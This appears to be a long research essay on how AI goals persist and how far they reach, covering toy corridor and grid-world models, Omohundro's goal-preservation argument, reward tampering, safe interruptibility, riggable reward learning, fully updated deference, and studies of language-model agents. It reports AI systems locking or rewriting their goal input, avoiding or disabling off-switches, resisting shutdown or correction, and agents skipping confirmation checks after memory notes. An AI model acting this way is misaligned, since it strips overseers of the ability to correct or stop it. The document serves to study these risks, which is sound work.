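A goal's *persistence* is how many tasks it lasts for. Its *range* is which outcomes count towards it, and in particular how late they can occur. Goals with high or low persistence can each have a long or short range, and all four combinations exist, although people often assume that a persistent goal has a long range.

| | Only outcomes during the task count | Later outcomes count too |
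|---|---|---|
| Supplied goal | "Translate this sentence" | "Keep this archive readable for a century" |
| Internal goal | A chess program plays to win the current game | The patient robot tries to maximise its time in cell 1 over 110 episodes |

The chess program has the same goal in every game, yet it would never lose one game to improve its chances in later ones. The archivist's instruction might come from a client who gives the system a different job next week, but whether the instruction is carried out successfully depends on what happens decades later.

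A system has reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources when its goal has a long range. A system looking after the archive has these reasons even though a client supplied its goal, and it would also have a reason to resist being given a different job next week. The chess program has little reason to plan beyond the current game. Drexler's argument about instrumental convergence requires services with short-range goals, and supplying the goals doesn't guarantee that their range is short.

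In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares two instructions. One is to make as many paperclips as possible across all time and space, and the other is to make three to five before 5 p.m. today. The second gives a system much less reason to seize power, because it can get over 99% of the available value without doing so. But an early deadline isn't a complete safeguard. Carlsmith notes that even "solve this maths problem correctly" could lead a sufficiently determined system to take over a great many computers to check its answer repeatedly.

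### The corridor over two days

Range can affect behaviour even when two systems obey every instruction. Suppose the robot in the corridor has one six-step episode each day and earns 1 point for every step that ends in the cell named by the card. It starts in cell 3, and today's card reads L. A crate now stands between the robot and cell 1. Climbing over the crate takes two extra steps, and pushing it permanently out of the way takes three. At night the operator returns the robot to cell 3 but leaves the crate where it is. Tomorrow's card will read L with probability 0.8 and R with probability 0.2.

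| | Today, card L | Tomorrow, if L | Tomorrow, if R | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs over the crate | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Moves the crate | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.0 |

Moving the crate lowers today's reward by 1 point. It raises tomorrow's by 2 points if the card again reads L, and makes no difference if the card reads R, because the crate isn't on the way to cell 5. A robot that counts only today's reward compares 2 with 3 and climbs. For a robot that counts both days, scoring each by that day's card, the expected gain from moving the crate is −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6, so it moves the crate.

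Both robots obey every card, so swapping the card turns either one round, and the test for dependence on the goal input can't distinguish them. A tester could instead change something that matters only tomorrow. If she lowers the probability of another L from 0.8 to 0.4, the two-day robot expects to lose 0.2 by moving the crate and climbs over it instead. It also climbs over the crate if it believes her promise to put the crate back overnight. Neither change affects the one-day robot.

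The two-day robot carries over part of its standing rule, namely the period over which it adds up reward, but not today's destination. A third robot might read L as "be in cell 1 today and tomorrow". It would also move the crate, gaining 1 point under that reading, but tomorrow it would go left even if the card read R. It would disobey that card because it had extended a supplied goal to a second day.

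The two-day robot could be what its owner wants, like a cook who sharpens the knives before going home. But if a different client pays for each day, today's client loses a point so that tomorrow's can benefit, without having agreed to it. Drexler's picture of bounded services rules out this trade, and a record showing that the robot obeyed its instructions wouldn't reveal it.

### Two senses of "episode"

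If an episode lasts two days, the two-day robot looks no further than the current episode, but it still moves the crate. One needs a way to decide how long an episode is before saying whether a goal reaches beyond it.

Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of "episode". An *intuitive episode* is a natural-looking unit that developers have chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, usually with a reward at the end. An *incentivized episode* is the period over which training directly pushes the system to care about consequences. If training ran from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no event after July could have influenced how training adjusted the system, but it can be much shorter. A *beyond-episode goal* is one that makes a system care about consequences after the incentivized episode.

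Suppose a trainer in the corridor example adjusts the robot every evening using only that day's score. The incentivized episode is then one day, and moving the crate counts against the robot. If she instead adds the scores from both days before adjusting the robot, the incentivized episode is two days, even if her notes define an episode differently.

The two senses can differ without anybody intending it. In an example Carlsmith discusses, an agent chooses each day, which the designers call an episode, between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Krueger and colleagues tried this with simple learners. Carlsmith reports that a standard policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they bring more reward on the same day, learned to take the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, sometimes learned to give on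 about 90% of days, even though the designers had set it to ignore future episodes. A learner that usually gives will usually have received 10 points from the day before, so giving is correlated with high scores in its records, although taking would have brought 1 point more on any particular day.

Selection outside the main training process can have a similar effect. Suppose developers let a thousand agents play a hundred games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrifices earlier games to prepare for the last one has an advantage, even if everyone calls each game a separate episode.

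Training can also produce a beyond-episode goal without directly rewarding it. Carlsmith expects this mainly because goals don't automatically come with time limits. A system that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and may still have that goal after the five minutes are up. But training will penalise such a goal whenever it reduces reward within the episode. If the system spends its five minutes writing to the world's mathematicians, because that makes an eventual solution more likely, it will score badly.

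That penalty depends on the system facing such a choice during training. If there was never a crate in the corridor, the one-day and two-day robots scored the same, and training favored neither. Carlsmith therefore suggests offering systems chances to trade reward now for reward later, and training them not to accept. He thinks this works best before a system understands that it is in training, because a system that understands could decline the trade to keep its long-range goal, much as the patient robot obeyed its first ten cards. It is also unclear what units a time limit would have. A system might learn to finish within a hundred keystrokes, and nobody knows how that would translate into days outside its training environment.

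Limiting how far ahead a system's goals reach is valuable if the limit holds. If no attempt to take power from humans could succeed within six months, a system that cares only about reward within a one-month episode has no reason to join one. The protection weakens as episodes get longer. A long-range goal also doesn't have to come from training. Carlsmith mostly discusses goals that training produces, but he notes that user inputs may largely shape the goals of agents built on language models, and that these agents could also hide their goals if they ended up with bad ones.

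### Memory and atomic tasks

Drexler wrote in 2019 that computational systems don't have to accumulate changes of state over time or pursue outcomes beyond an immediate, "atomic" task, and that by default they do neither. He thought that people who assumed otherwise were generalising from animals, which exist continuously and learn from their own experience. Developers can instead collect experience from many copies of a system, train a new version, and start a fresh copy for each job. He also thought that copies without memory had a safety advantage, because each makes a single decision with no knowledge of earlier ones, which makes it hard for several systems to collude.

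Such copies are still possible, since anyone who runs a language model can start it with an empty memory. But the claim about memory no longer describes the default well. *RaMem* (2026) describes agents moving from isolated tasks to long interactions, with persistent memory as a key way to maintain continuity. This appeals to users because they don't have to repeat their preferences in every conversation.

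*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how a goal for one task can persist through an agent's notes. In its experiments, agents did routine coding chores and wrote notes for later sessions. In some sessions the user said "you should prioritize speed here", with "here" limiting the goal to that chore. Depending on the model, a judge classified between 77% and 99% of the notes as stating a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied the priority to that chore.

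In other sessions, the user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor task, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. Liang and colleagues then gave a fresh session the agent's note and a simulated task with much higher stakes, where a check would have revealed a problem. Without memory, two of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, acted without the check in under 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks.

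Better notes would solve only part of this. Liang and colleagues write sc(H) for the situations where the lesson of an earlier session H actually applies, and sc(m) for the situations the memory m covers as written. A note is too broad if sc(m) includes anything outside sc(H). A complete transcript can't be too broad in this sense, because it is the record of the session. Yet when the agents received transcripts instead of notes, the same two models still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs, because they inferred a general rule from a permission whose limits were visible in the transcript.

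The experimenters chose later tasks that the original permission didn't cover and loaded the memory automatically, so these percentages don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The low rates without memory support part of Drexler's case, because the same weights behaved much more cautiously in a fresh session. But on one type of task, Sonnet 5 skipped the check in a third of runs even without memory. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends letting agents keep some memory, but as little as possible, and letting people review and revoke it.

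The experiments are about persistence, and they leave Drexler's claim about range untouched. An agent that always hurries has a persistent goal, but nothing in these results suggests that it would work more slowly today in order to be faster tomorrow. It is closer to the chess program than to the patient robot. (Whether agents drift away from a goal they still have in front of them is a separate matter, which other experiments measure.)

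Long tasks are a harder test of the claim about range. A game of Craftax is a bounded task, but its subtasks can't be judged separately. Gallego compares two ways of carrying out a subtask. One succeeds with probability 0.9 but leaves the player so depleted that the chance of then finishing the game is 0.2, for an overall chance of 0.18. The other succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves the player well supplied, with a 0.5 chance of finishing, for an overall chance of 0.40. A program that judged the subtask on its own would choose the first, even though the second gives it a better chance of finishing the game. Among the changes that the coding agents proposed, those that helped the program more in reaching the next floor tended to help it less in reaching the last one. Developers who want good results on long tasks therefore have a reason to reward systems for looking past the current step.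 That is compatible with Drexler's idea of a bounded service as long as the whole task ends, but the range grows with the task.

Memory could also extend the range beyond the task. Writing a useful note is like moving the crate, since it takes effort now and saves effort in a later session. *RaMem* mentions AgeMem, a system that treats memory operations as actions and improves them through reinforcement learning. If developers reward such actions according to how well later sessions go, the incentivized episode includes those sessions, even if each one has its own supplied and bounded task. Training would then push the system to add up reward across tasks, as the two-day robot does. Under Drexler's way of dividing work, a separate service could write the notes, so that the reward for the system doing today's task would not depend on later tasks. Training that service would still have to take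 later sessions into account, but the service would only write notes.

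## What the agent does to its own goal input

An assistant that writes notes for its next session is partly writing its own instructions. The proof that turns a supplied goal into part of the state doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the system's actions can't change g during an episode. Without that assumption, "pursue the supplied goal" is ambiguous, and how a system interprets it determines whether it leaves its goal input alone, protects it or rewrites it.

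### Three ways to score a goal that changes

Write g_t for the goal on the card during step t, and k for the present step. A robot deciding what to do at step k has to add up rewards for steps that haven't happened yet, and the card may change before they do. It could follow any of these rules:

- The *tracking rule* scores each step by the goal held at that step, R(s_t, g_t).
- The *far-sighted rule* scores all the remaining steps by the present goal, R(s_t, g_k), and foresees that the robot's later choices will follow whatever goal the card shows by then.
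- The *blinkered rule* also scores all the remaining steps by the present goal, but plans as if that goal will never change.

The robot rereads the card and repeats the calculation at every step. A blinkered robot need not believe anything false. It may know that the operator is coming but leave this out of its planning, as a juror can disregard evidence she has heard.

Suppose an episode lasts eight steps and starts in cell 3. Each step that ends in the cell named by the card earns 1 point under L and 3 under R. The card shows L, and the robot knows that the operator will change it to R after step 4. Cell 3 has a switch that flips the card and a lock that fixes it for the rest of the episode. Using either takes one step.

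| Plan | Tracking score | Far-sighted score | Blinkered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the card to R, then go right | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right at once and wait for the change | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock the card at L, then go left | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Go left and leave the card alone | 6 | 3 | 7 |

The tracking robot flips the card. It loses one step at the switch, reaches cell 5 on step 3 and earns 3 points on each of the last six steps.

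The far-sighted robot counts only steps spent in cell 1, because the card currently indicates that cell. If it leaves the card alone, it will collect 3 points by step 4 and then, seeing R, walk towards cell 5. Locking the card takes a step but keeps the robot in cell 1 until the end.

The blinkered robot expects to spend seven steps in cell 1, and using the lock would only take away one of them. When the operator changes the card, the robot obeys, although it did nothing to prepare for the change. It turns round and reaches cell 5 on the last step.

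A tester can tell the robots apart by varying the conditions that give each one a reason to act on the card. If the operator cancels the change, leaving the card alone earns either robot 7 points. The far-sighted robot no longer locks it, which would earn 6, but the tracking robot still flips it, which earns 18. If the change goes ahead and R earns only 1 point, the tracking robot gets 6 points for either flipping or locking the card and 4 for leaving it alone, so it still stops the card from changing, but either letter will do. The far-sighted robot's choice depends on how likely the change is, not on how much R earns. If the operator changes the card with probability q, leaving it alone is worth 7 − 4q points, so the robot locks it when q is above ¼.

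Take away the operator, the switch and the lock, and all three robots go left and spend seven steps in cell 1.

Counting the goal as part of the state amounts to adopting the tracking rule once the goal can change, because the fixed objective gives reward R(s, a, g) for whatever g the current state contains. If a designer builds a robot to maximise that objective and later installs a switch that lets it change g, the robot will rewrite its instructions.

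No choice of payments fixes this. Let x be the payment for a step in cell 1 under L, and y the payment for a step in cell 5 under R, both positive. The blinkered robot's actual behaviour earns 3x + y, locking earns 6x and flipping earns 6y. For the blinkered behaviour to be at least as good as locking, y must be at least 3x. For it to be at least as good as flipping, 3x must be at least 5y. Both can't be true, so a robot that maximises payments for obeying the card will never treat the card as the blinkered robot does. (The copy of its policy table, U, still fits it, as it fits everything.)

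### Why an agent would guard its goal

The far-sighted rule underlies a well-known argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The basic AI drives* (2008) describes tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them, including a tendency to keep the same goals. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. After the change, the agent would work against everything it wants now, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to prevent the change.

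The argument's two premises are that the agent judges the future by its present goal and that it understands a changed goal would change what it does. The far-sighted rule combines both. A tracking robot doesn't meet the first premise and a blinkered robot doesn't act on the second, so the tendency doesn't follow from intelligence or from having a goal. The goal must also cover a long enough period. A far-sighted robot that counted only the first four steps would leave the lock alone, since the change comes too late to affect what it counts. The chess robot in Omohundro's talk resists being unplugged because it aims to go on playing, unlike a program that aims only to win the current game.

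One could try to restore the earlier assumption by preventing the agent from changing its goal input. Omohundro was pessimistic about such barriers because he thought a capable system would treat them as problems to solve. For example, a system given an aversion to editing its own code might build other agents to run an edited version.

He allowed three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because a utility function has to be stored somewhere. If an agent's utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, the agent should overwrite the function. The stored function might also take up so much memory that deleting rarely used parts is worthwhile. Finally, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show its rivals the change, because a credible threat deters them. He credited this last case to Carl Shulman and found it the most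 interesting of the three.

### Rocks and diamonds

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) compared the three rules in one small world and worked out what each depends on. They traced the idea of using the present reward function to score the future to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for programs that could rewrite any part of themselves.

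Their agent walks round a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but by mistake the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both numbers. Two other tiles represent the numbers, and stepping on one reverses the sign of the number it represents.

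An optimal agent with the tracking rule sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. With the far-sighted rule, it walks round the user, keeps off the number tiles and gathers rocks. With the blinkered rule it neither avoids the user nor touches the numbers, and it ends up gathering diamonds, as intended. (These are deductions about optimal agents, not results from training.)

Everitt and colleagues explain the pattern with a diagram whose arrows show causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to the reward it is maximising. Under the tracking rule, a short chain runs from action to goal to reward. Under the far-sighted rule, the chain is longer: the action affects the later goal, which affects the later action, which affects the state on which the reward depends. The blinkered rule breaks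 this chain because, in the agent's plan, no later action depends on a later goal. The diagrams can prove that an agent has no reason to influence something, but not that it has one. Even under the tracking rule, for example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state has nothing to gain from changing its reward function.

The results for the far-sighted and blinkered rules also need assumptions about the world:

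- The goal is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does.
- The goal is *uninformative*, meaning that it carries no information about how the world will respond to actions.
- Rewards are *state-based*, meaning that they depend on the state of the world and not on which goal the agent has at the time.

If all three conditions hold, a far-sighted agent can only want to preserve its goal. A blinkered agent has no reason to influence its goal at all if the goal is private and rewards are state-based. This is true even if the goal is informative, because the agent plans as if it will never see a later goal.

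Omohundro's exceptions are cases where these assumptions fail. The agent that wants a zero in its own memory has a reward that isn't state-based. The bulky utility function isn't private, since it takes up memory the agent could use for something else. The threat of revenge, which works because rivals can read it, isn't private either. In the corridor, card L wouldn't be private if it also unlocked a door. Everitt and colleagues suggest how a goal could be informative. If the user reacts to a changed goal, the reaction may reveal something useful, so a far-sighted agent might change its goal to find out.

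### Acting as if nobody will interfere

The blinkered rule grew out of work on off-switches. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong described a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is caught in the rain, someone has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, even though its reward function is correct, because the shutdowns make the outdoor job look less valuable than it is. It might also learn to disable its off-switch.

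They wanted an agent to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, however often people had done so before. One of their proofs uses an agent for which each later reward counts half as much as the one before. It can stay where it is never interrupted and earn 0.9 at every step, worth 1.8 in total. Or it can take a route that gives 1 at every step, worth 2 if nobody interrupts it. If interruptions happen at least half the time on that route, its value falls to 1.75 or less, so an agent that takes them into account chooses the place without interruptions. The agent they wanted would still choose the other route, because it would value that route at 2.

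Some learning methods already work like this. After each step, Q-learning adjusts its estimate of an action's value using the best action available next. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. If the operator forces the robot to stop, Sarsa lowers its estimates for the actions that led to the stop, but Q-learning doesn't, because stopping wasn't the best action available. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the long run if interruptions leave it enough chances to explore. They also fixed Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from its own policy whenever the operator has forced a different one. Everitt and colleagues applied the same idea to changes of goal.

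The drawback is that a blinkered agent doesn't protect its goal from accidents. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that a draught will turn the card over after step 4 and that closing a window in cell 3 takes one step. The far-sighted robot closes the window. The blinkered robot leaves it open and later walks to cell 5, even though nobody wants it there. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two rules depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let the user change it.

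A better robot would let the operator in and keep the draught out, but neither rule distinguishes between them. Orseau and Armstrong build the distinction into the machinery, so that only certain signals, such as a digitally signed message, trigger an interruption. That helps as long as the machinery works, but a blinkered robot has no reason to look after the part that checks the signature.

The blinkered robot also won't prepare for a predictable change. When the operator arrives, it is in cell 1, as far as possible from where it is about to go. Orseau and Armstrong left open a similar case, which they thought might need a completely different solution. In that case, an agent knows that it will be interrupted at 2 a.m. every night, and people would want it to leave its work in good order beforehand and accept the interruption.

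An agent with no reason to interfere with its goal input may also have no reason to avoid interfering. If the quickest way to cell 1 involved cutting the cable of the operator's remote control, the blinkered robot would cut it. In the grid world, it corrected its goal only because the user was in its path. If the user had been standing in a far corner, it would have kept gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues leave such side effects to later work.

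A capable system might not keep the blinkered rule if it could rewrite itself. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to get rid of any habit that wastes resources by their own standards, such as travelling in circles. A blinkered robot whose card flips every two steps wastes most of its time walking. But it doesn't include the flips in its plans, so it doesn't foresee the waste. As long as it judges changes to itself by the same rule, it has no reason to replace the rule. Competitors who noticed the weakness could still exploit it.

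### Learning the goal as a fact

The robots so far have treated the card as their goal. A designer could instead make the goal a fact about the world, such as what the operator really wants, and have the robot treat the card as evidence of it. Flipping the card would then be pointless, because it wouldn't change what the operator wants.

An agent can simply learn its goal only if there is a fact to learn. Otherwise, an agent that learns its goal is also choosing it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) suggested picturing such an agent as a series of agents, each using new information to determine its successors' values. Each agent then has a motive to be selective about that information.

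Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, made this precise. Let a history h be everything the agent does and observes in an episode. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after each history. Let μ stand for the environment, meaning a complete account of how the world responds to actions. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment settles which reward function is right, or at least how probable each one is, and the history is only evidence about the environment:

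P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summing over all environments μ.

A weaker property is that the agent can't shift the result on average. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point on, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and *riggable* otherwise.

Their example is a child who can ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, because it gives 10 points if the child's goal is to be a banker, while medicine gives 1 point if the goal is to be a doctor. The kind of learning depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

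| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. If they disagree and the child already knows what each will say, the child chooses the answer by choosing which parent to ask, and asks the mother.

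In the middle row, the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks, but the choice of parent still helps to determine the right career. Suppose that in one world the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the mother's answer is always correct, the right career in that world is banking. If the father's is always correct, it is medicine, yet no fact about that world could make both answers correct.

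This can matter even when the probability of each reward function stays the same. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

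Riggable learning is worse because it can lead an agent to choose a certain loss. Suppose the child loses a point for asking the mother, whatever career follows. The child still asks her, for 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 1, although the lost point makes asking her worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that unriggable learning never leads to a certain loss of this kind, and that every riggable process will lead to one after a suitable reshuffling of its reward functions. The tracking robot's visit to the switch is similar, since a robot whose only goal was to be in cell 5 would go straight there, and one whose only goal was to be in cell 1 would go left.

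They then trained Q-learning agents in a small grid, with the father one square to the west, the mother two squares to the east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Every turn cost 0.1 points, and the experimenters counted the mother's answer as correct. When she was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent still went to ask her before fetching the money, and scored 9.5. An agent with uninfluenceable learning went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them. Until it asked, its goal counted as undecided and half of the banker's reward still applied, so it took the money for a nominal 4.9 points, but scored −0.1 by the correct reward function.

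Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by adding a counterfactual. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write that function itself. If we instead tell it to maximise whatever someone would have written had we never switched it on, forging the letter doesn't change its goal. In the corridor, the goal would be the cell that the card would have named if the robot had stayed in its box.

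But operators often change their instructions because of what a system has just done. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with a counterfactual goal may ignore an update that wouldn't have happened in the imagined case. If the operator changes the card to R because she has seen the robot crushing something in cell 1, her reason for the change doesn't exist in the world where the robot stayed in its box. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process that people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable. So uninfluenceable learning gives up much of the appeal of supplied goals, because it requires designers to settle a great deal in advance.

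### When the agent has learned enough

An agent that treats instructions as evidence also needs them less as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw this as an obstacle to getting an AI system to accept correction by making it unsure of its own goal. The essay *The problem of 'fully updated deference'* explains this approach and why it may fail.

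Suppose the robot thinks the operator is equally likely to want it in cell 1 or cell 5, and it earns 1 point for each step it spends in the right cell. It starts in cell 3 and has eight steps left. The operator knows which cell is right and can take over by remote control, but her steering takes two extra steps.

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guess, and go there | 3.5 |
| Let her steer | 5 |
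| Ask her, which takes one step, and then go there | 6 |

If only the first two options existed, the robot would hand over control to the person, as one would hope of an agent that knows it lacks information she has. But it can do better by getting that information from her and keeping control. It will refuse to hand over control even at the start, before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn.

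If the robot is right that she wants one of those two cells, she is better off, with 6 steps instead of 5. Now suppose she wants it in cell 2, which the robot doesn't consider possible. It asks, she says "left", and it goes to cell 1 and stays there, spending only one step in cell 2 on the way. If it had let her steer, she would have got 6 steps. When she reaches for the remote control, the robot can only interpret this as a sign that she might want cell 5, or as a mistake.

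Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a more lurid version. An AI system wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but is unsure which colour that is. People point out that if it lets them switch it off, they will at least get the colour right. The AI instead asks them their favourite colour. They say red, so it kills them and makes red paperclips.

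The obvious repairs interfere with one another. Making the system believe that it can't learn any more from people would remove its reason to defer to them. It defers only because it believes that what people do depends on the right answer, and if that is so, it can learn the answer by watching them. If nothing it could observe would settle the matter, it will eventually stop looking and maximise an average over the remaining possibilities, which amounts to having a fixed goal. The essay adds that, like the far-sighted robot with its card, the system will by default also resist attempts to replace its learning rule if the new rule would lead it to a different goal.

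Astral Codex Ten also printed objections from Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley develops *assistance games*. In these, an AI system tries to maximise a person's utility function without knowing what it is. Russell thought the argument undersold the advance, because finding a rule for learning human values is far easier than listing the values, just as writing a program for square roots is easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress towards a machine that nobody would need to stop, but not towards one that people could stop if the rule was wrong. Russell also maintained that the system would let people switch it off, and that it starts with weak assumptions and converges only gradually.

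The corridor example suggests why this is hard to settle in general. Weak assumptions help if they allow for cell 2, because the robot can then discover its error by asking a better question. How much they help depends on whether the designers' account of how people reveal what they want is roughly right, and a learner can't easily check that account using the same evidence it learns from. Everitt and colleagues point out that the learner never observes the true reward, so the designers have to specify how the evidence relates to that reward.

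They propose combining two of the designs. The agent would learn its goal in an uninfluenceable way, but plan as if nobody would ever change the learning process. It could then prepare for several goals that its user might turn out to have, which a purely blinkered agent can't do. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist. But it would also have no reason to resist an accident that corrupted the process.

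## What tests on language models can show

A designer wrote the rules that the robots in the corridor follow, but training produced the rule by which a language model uses its prompt. So researchers have to infer that rule from what the model does and from the activity inside its network.

### Finding a supplied goal inside a network

If a model had a goal of its own, it might be possible to find it by looking inside the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for one inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model had to cross square grids between 7 and 15 cells wide, some open and some mazes. Each prompt showed the whole grid as text, including the goal square, and the model chose one step at a time.

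The share of the model's steps that were on a shortest route fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or exchanging the start and goal squares made no significant difference. The last change resembles swapping the card in the corridor, and the model headed for the new goal about as well as for the old one.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken steps led towards it. They suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a small influence that no prompt supplied. The experiment can't show whether it is a slight aim of the model's own or just a habit, because it didn't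 test whether the model would find a new way to get a key when the usual one failed.

They trained *probes*, small separate networks that predict what each cell of the grid contains from the model's internal activity. The better probes got about 70% of cells right. Their top prediction for the goal's location was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids.

So the model does represent its goal internally, but that goal was supplied in the prompt. A probe learns by comparing the model's activity across grids with the goal in different places, so it can only detect a goal that varies with the prompt, not one that stays the same in every run. Successful decoding is therefore good evidence that a model takes in supplied goals, but no evidence either way about internal ones.

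The decoded maps may also explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often erred because it represented the grid inaccurately, not because it pursued its goal unreliably. But this figure needs a baseline, because often one or two of the four possible moves are correct, so some of the wrong steps would be right by chance even on an unrelated map.

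It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes find. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model's own position was different. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had worked, did not change the moves. The timing of the measurement matters too. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probes' accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while another decoder's accuracy on the next move rose from 42% to 66%. A researcher who measured only after the reasoning might wrongly conclude that the model had barely represented its goal.

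### How long an instructed goal lasts

Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), tested whether a supplied goal persists over a long task. They put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and every stock served one goal at the expense of the other. Over 30 trading quarters, the model received emails and news stories with arguments for the other goal, but no direct instruction to change.

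Let φ be the share of the available money that a model puts into stocks that fit its instructed goal. The drift score is

φ without pressure − φ under pressure,

or 0 if the result is negative. A model that invests 80% of its money as instructed when left alone, and 60% under pressure, scores 0.2. A second score covers inaction, by measuring how much of the final portfolio consists of stocks that the model should have sold.

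The four models in the study all date from 2024. When the prompt only stated the goal, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was emissions. Adding a few sentences that began by calling the stated goal "your one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder test, the system prompt instructed the model to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to return to cutting them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held on to the original goal longest. In 240 runs it never put new money into the wrong stocks, even after 64 quarters and roughly 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), though it kept many of the old stocks in the most difficult version. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored above 0.9 in the first test when the prompt stated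 the profit goal only weakly, so no single ranking describes how firmly the models hold a goal.

Arike and colleagues ran several tests to find out why models drifted. When they replaced the early quarters with one repeated token, keeping the total length the same, models usually drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with gibberish, drift increased with the amount of gibberish. Deleting the record of the early quarters but leaving the portfolio as it was stopped drift from increasing with the length of that phase. They concluded that models tend to continue the pattern of their own past behaviour, though they called the gibberish test only suggestive because most of its correlations weren't statistically significant.

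This kind of drift doesn't give the model a new internal goal that carries over to its next task, and is more like acting out of habit than choosing a goal. The weights never changed during these runs, and starting with an empty record removed the tendency.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an explicit prompt, they showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several of them continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the instructed goal. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where they ordered the queue in an emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

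Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini did not get a perfect score until the prompt stated that the budget it had to use included the stocks it already held.

Menon and colleagues also ran a test similar to swapping the card after the robot has read it. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited the original system prompt to make emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

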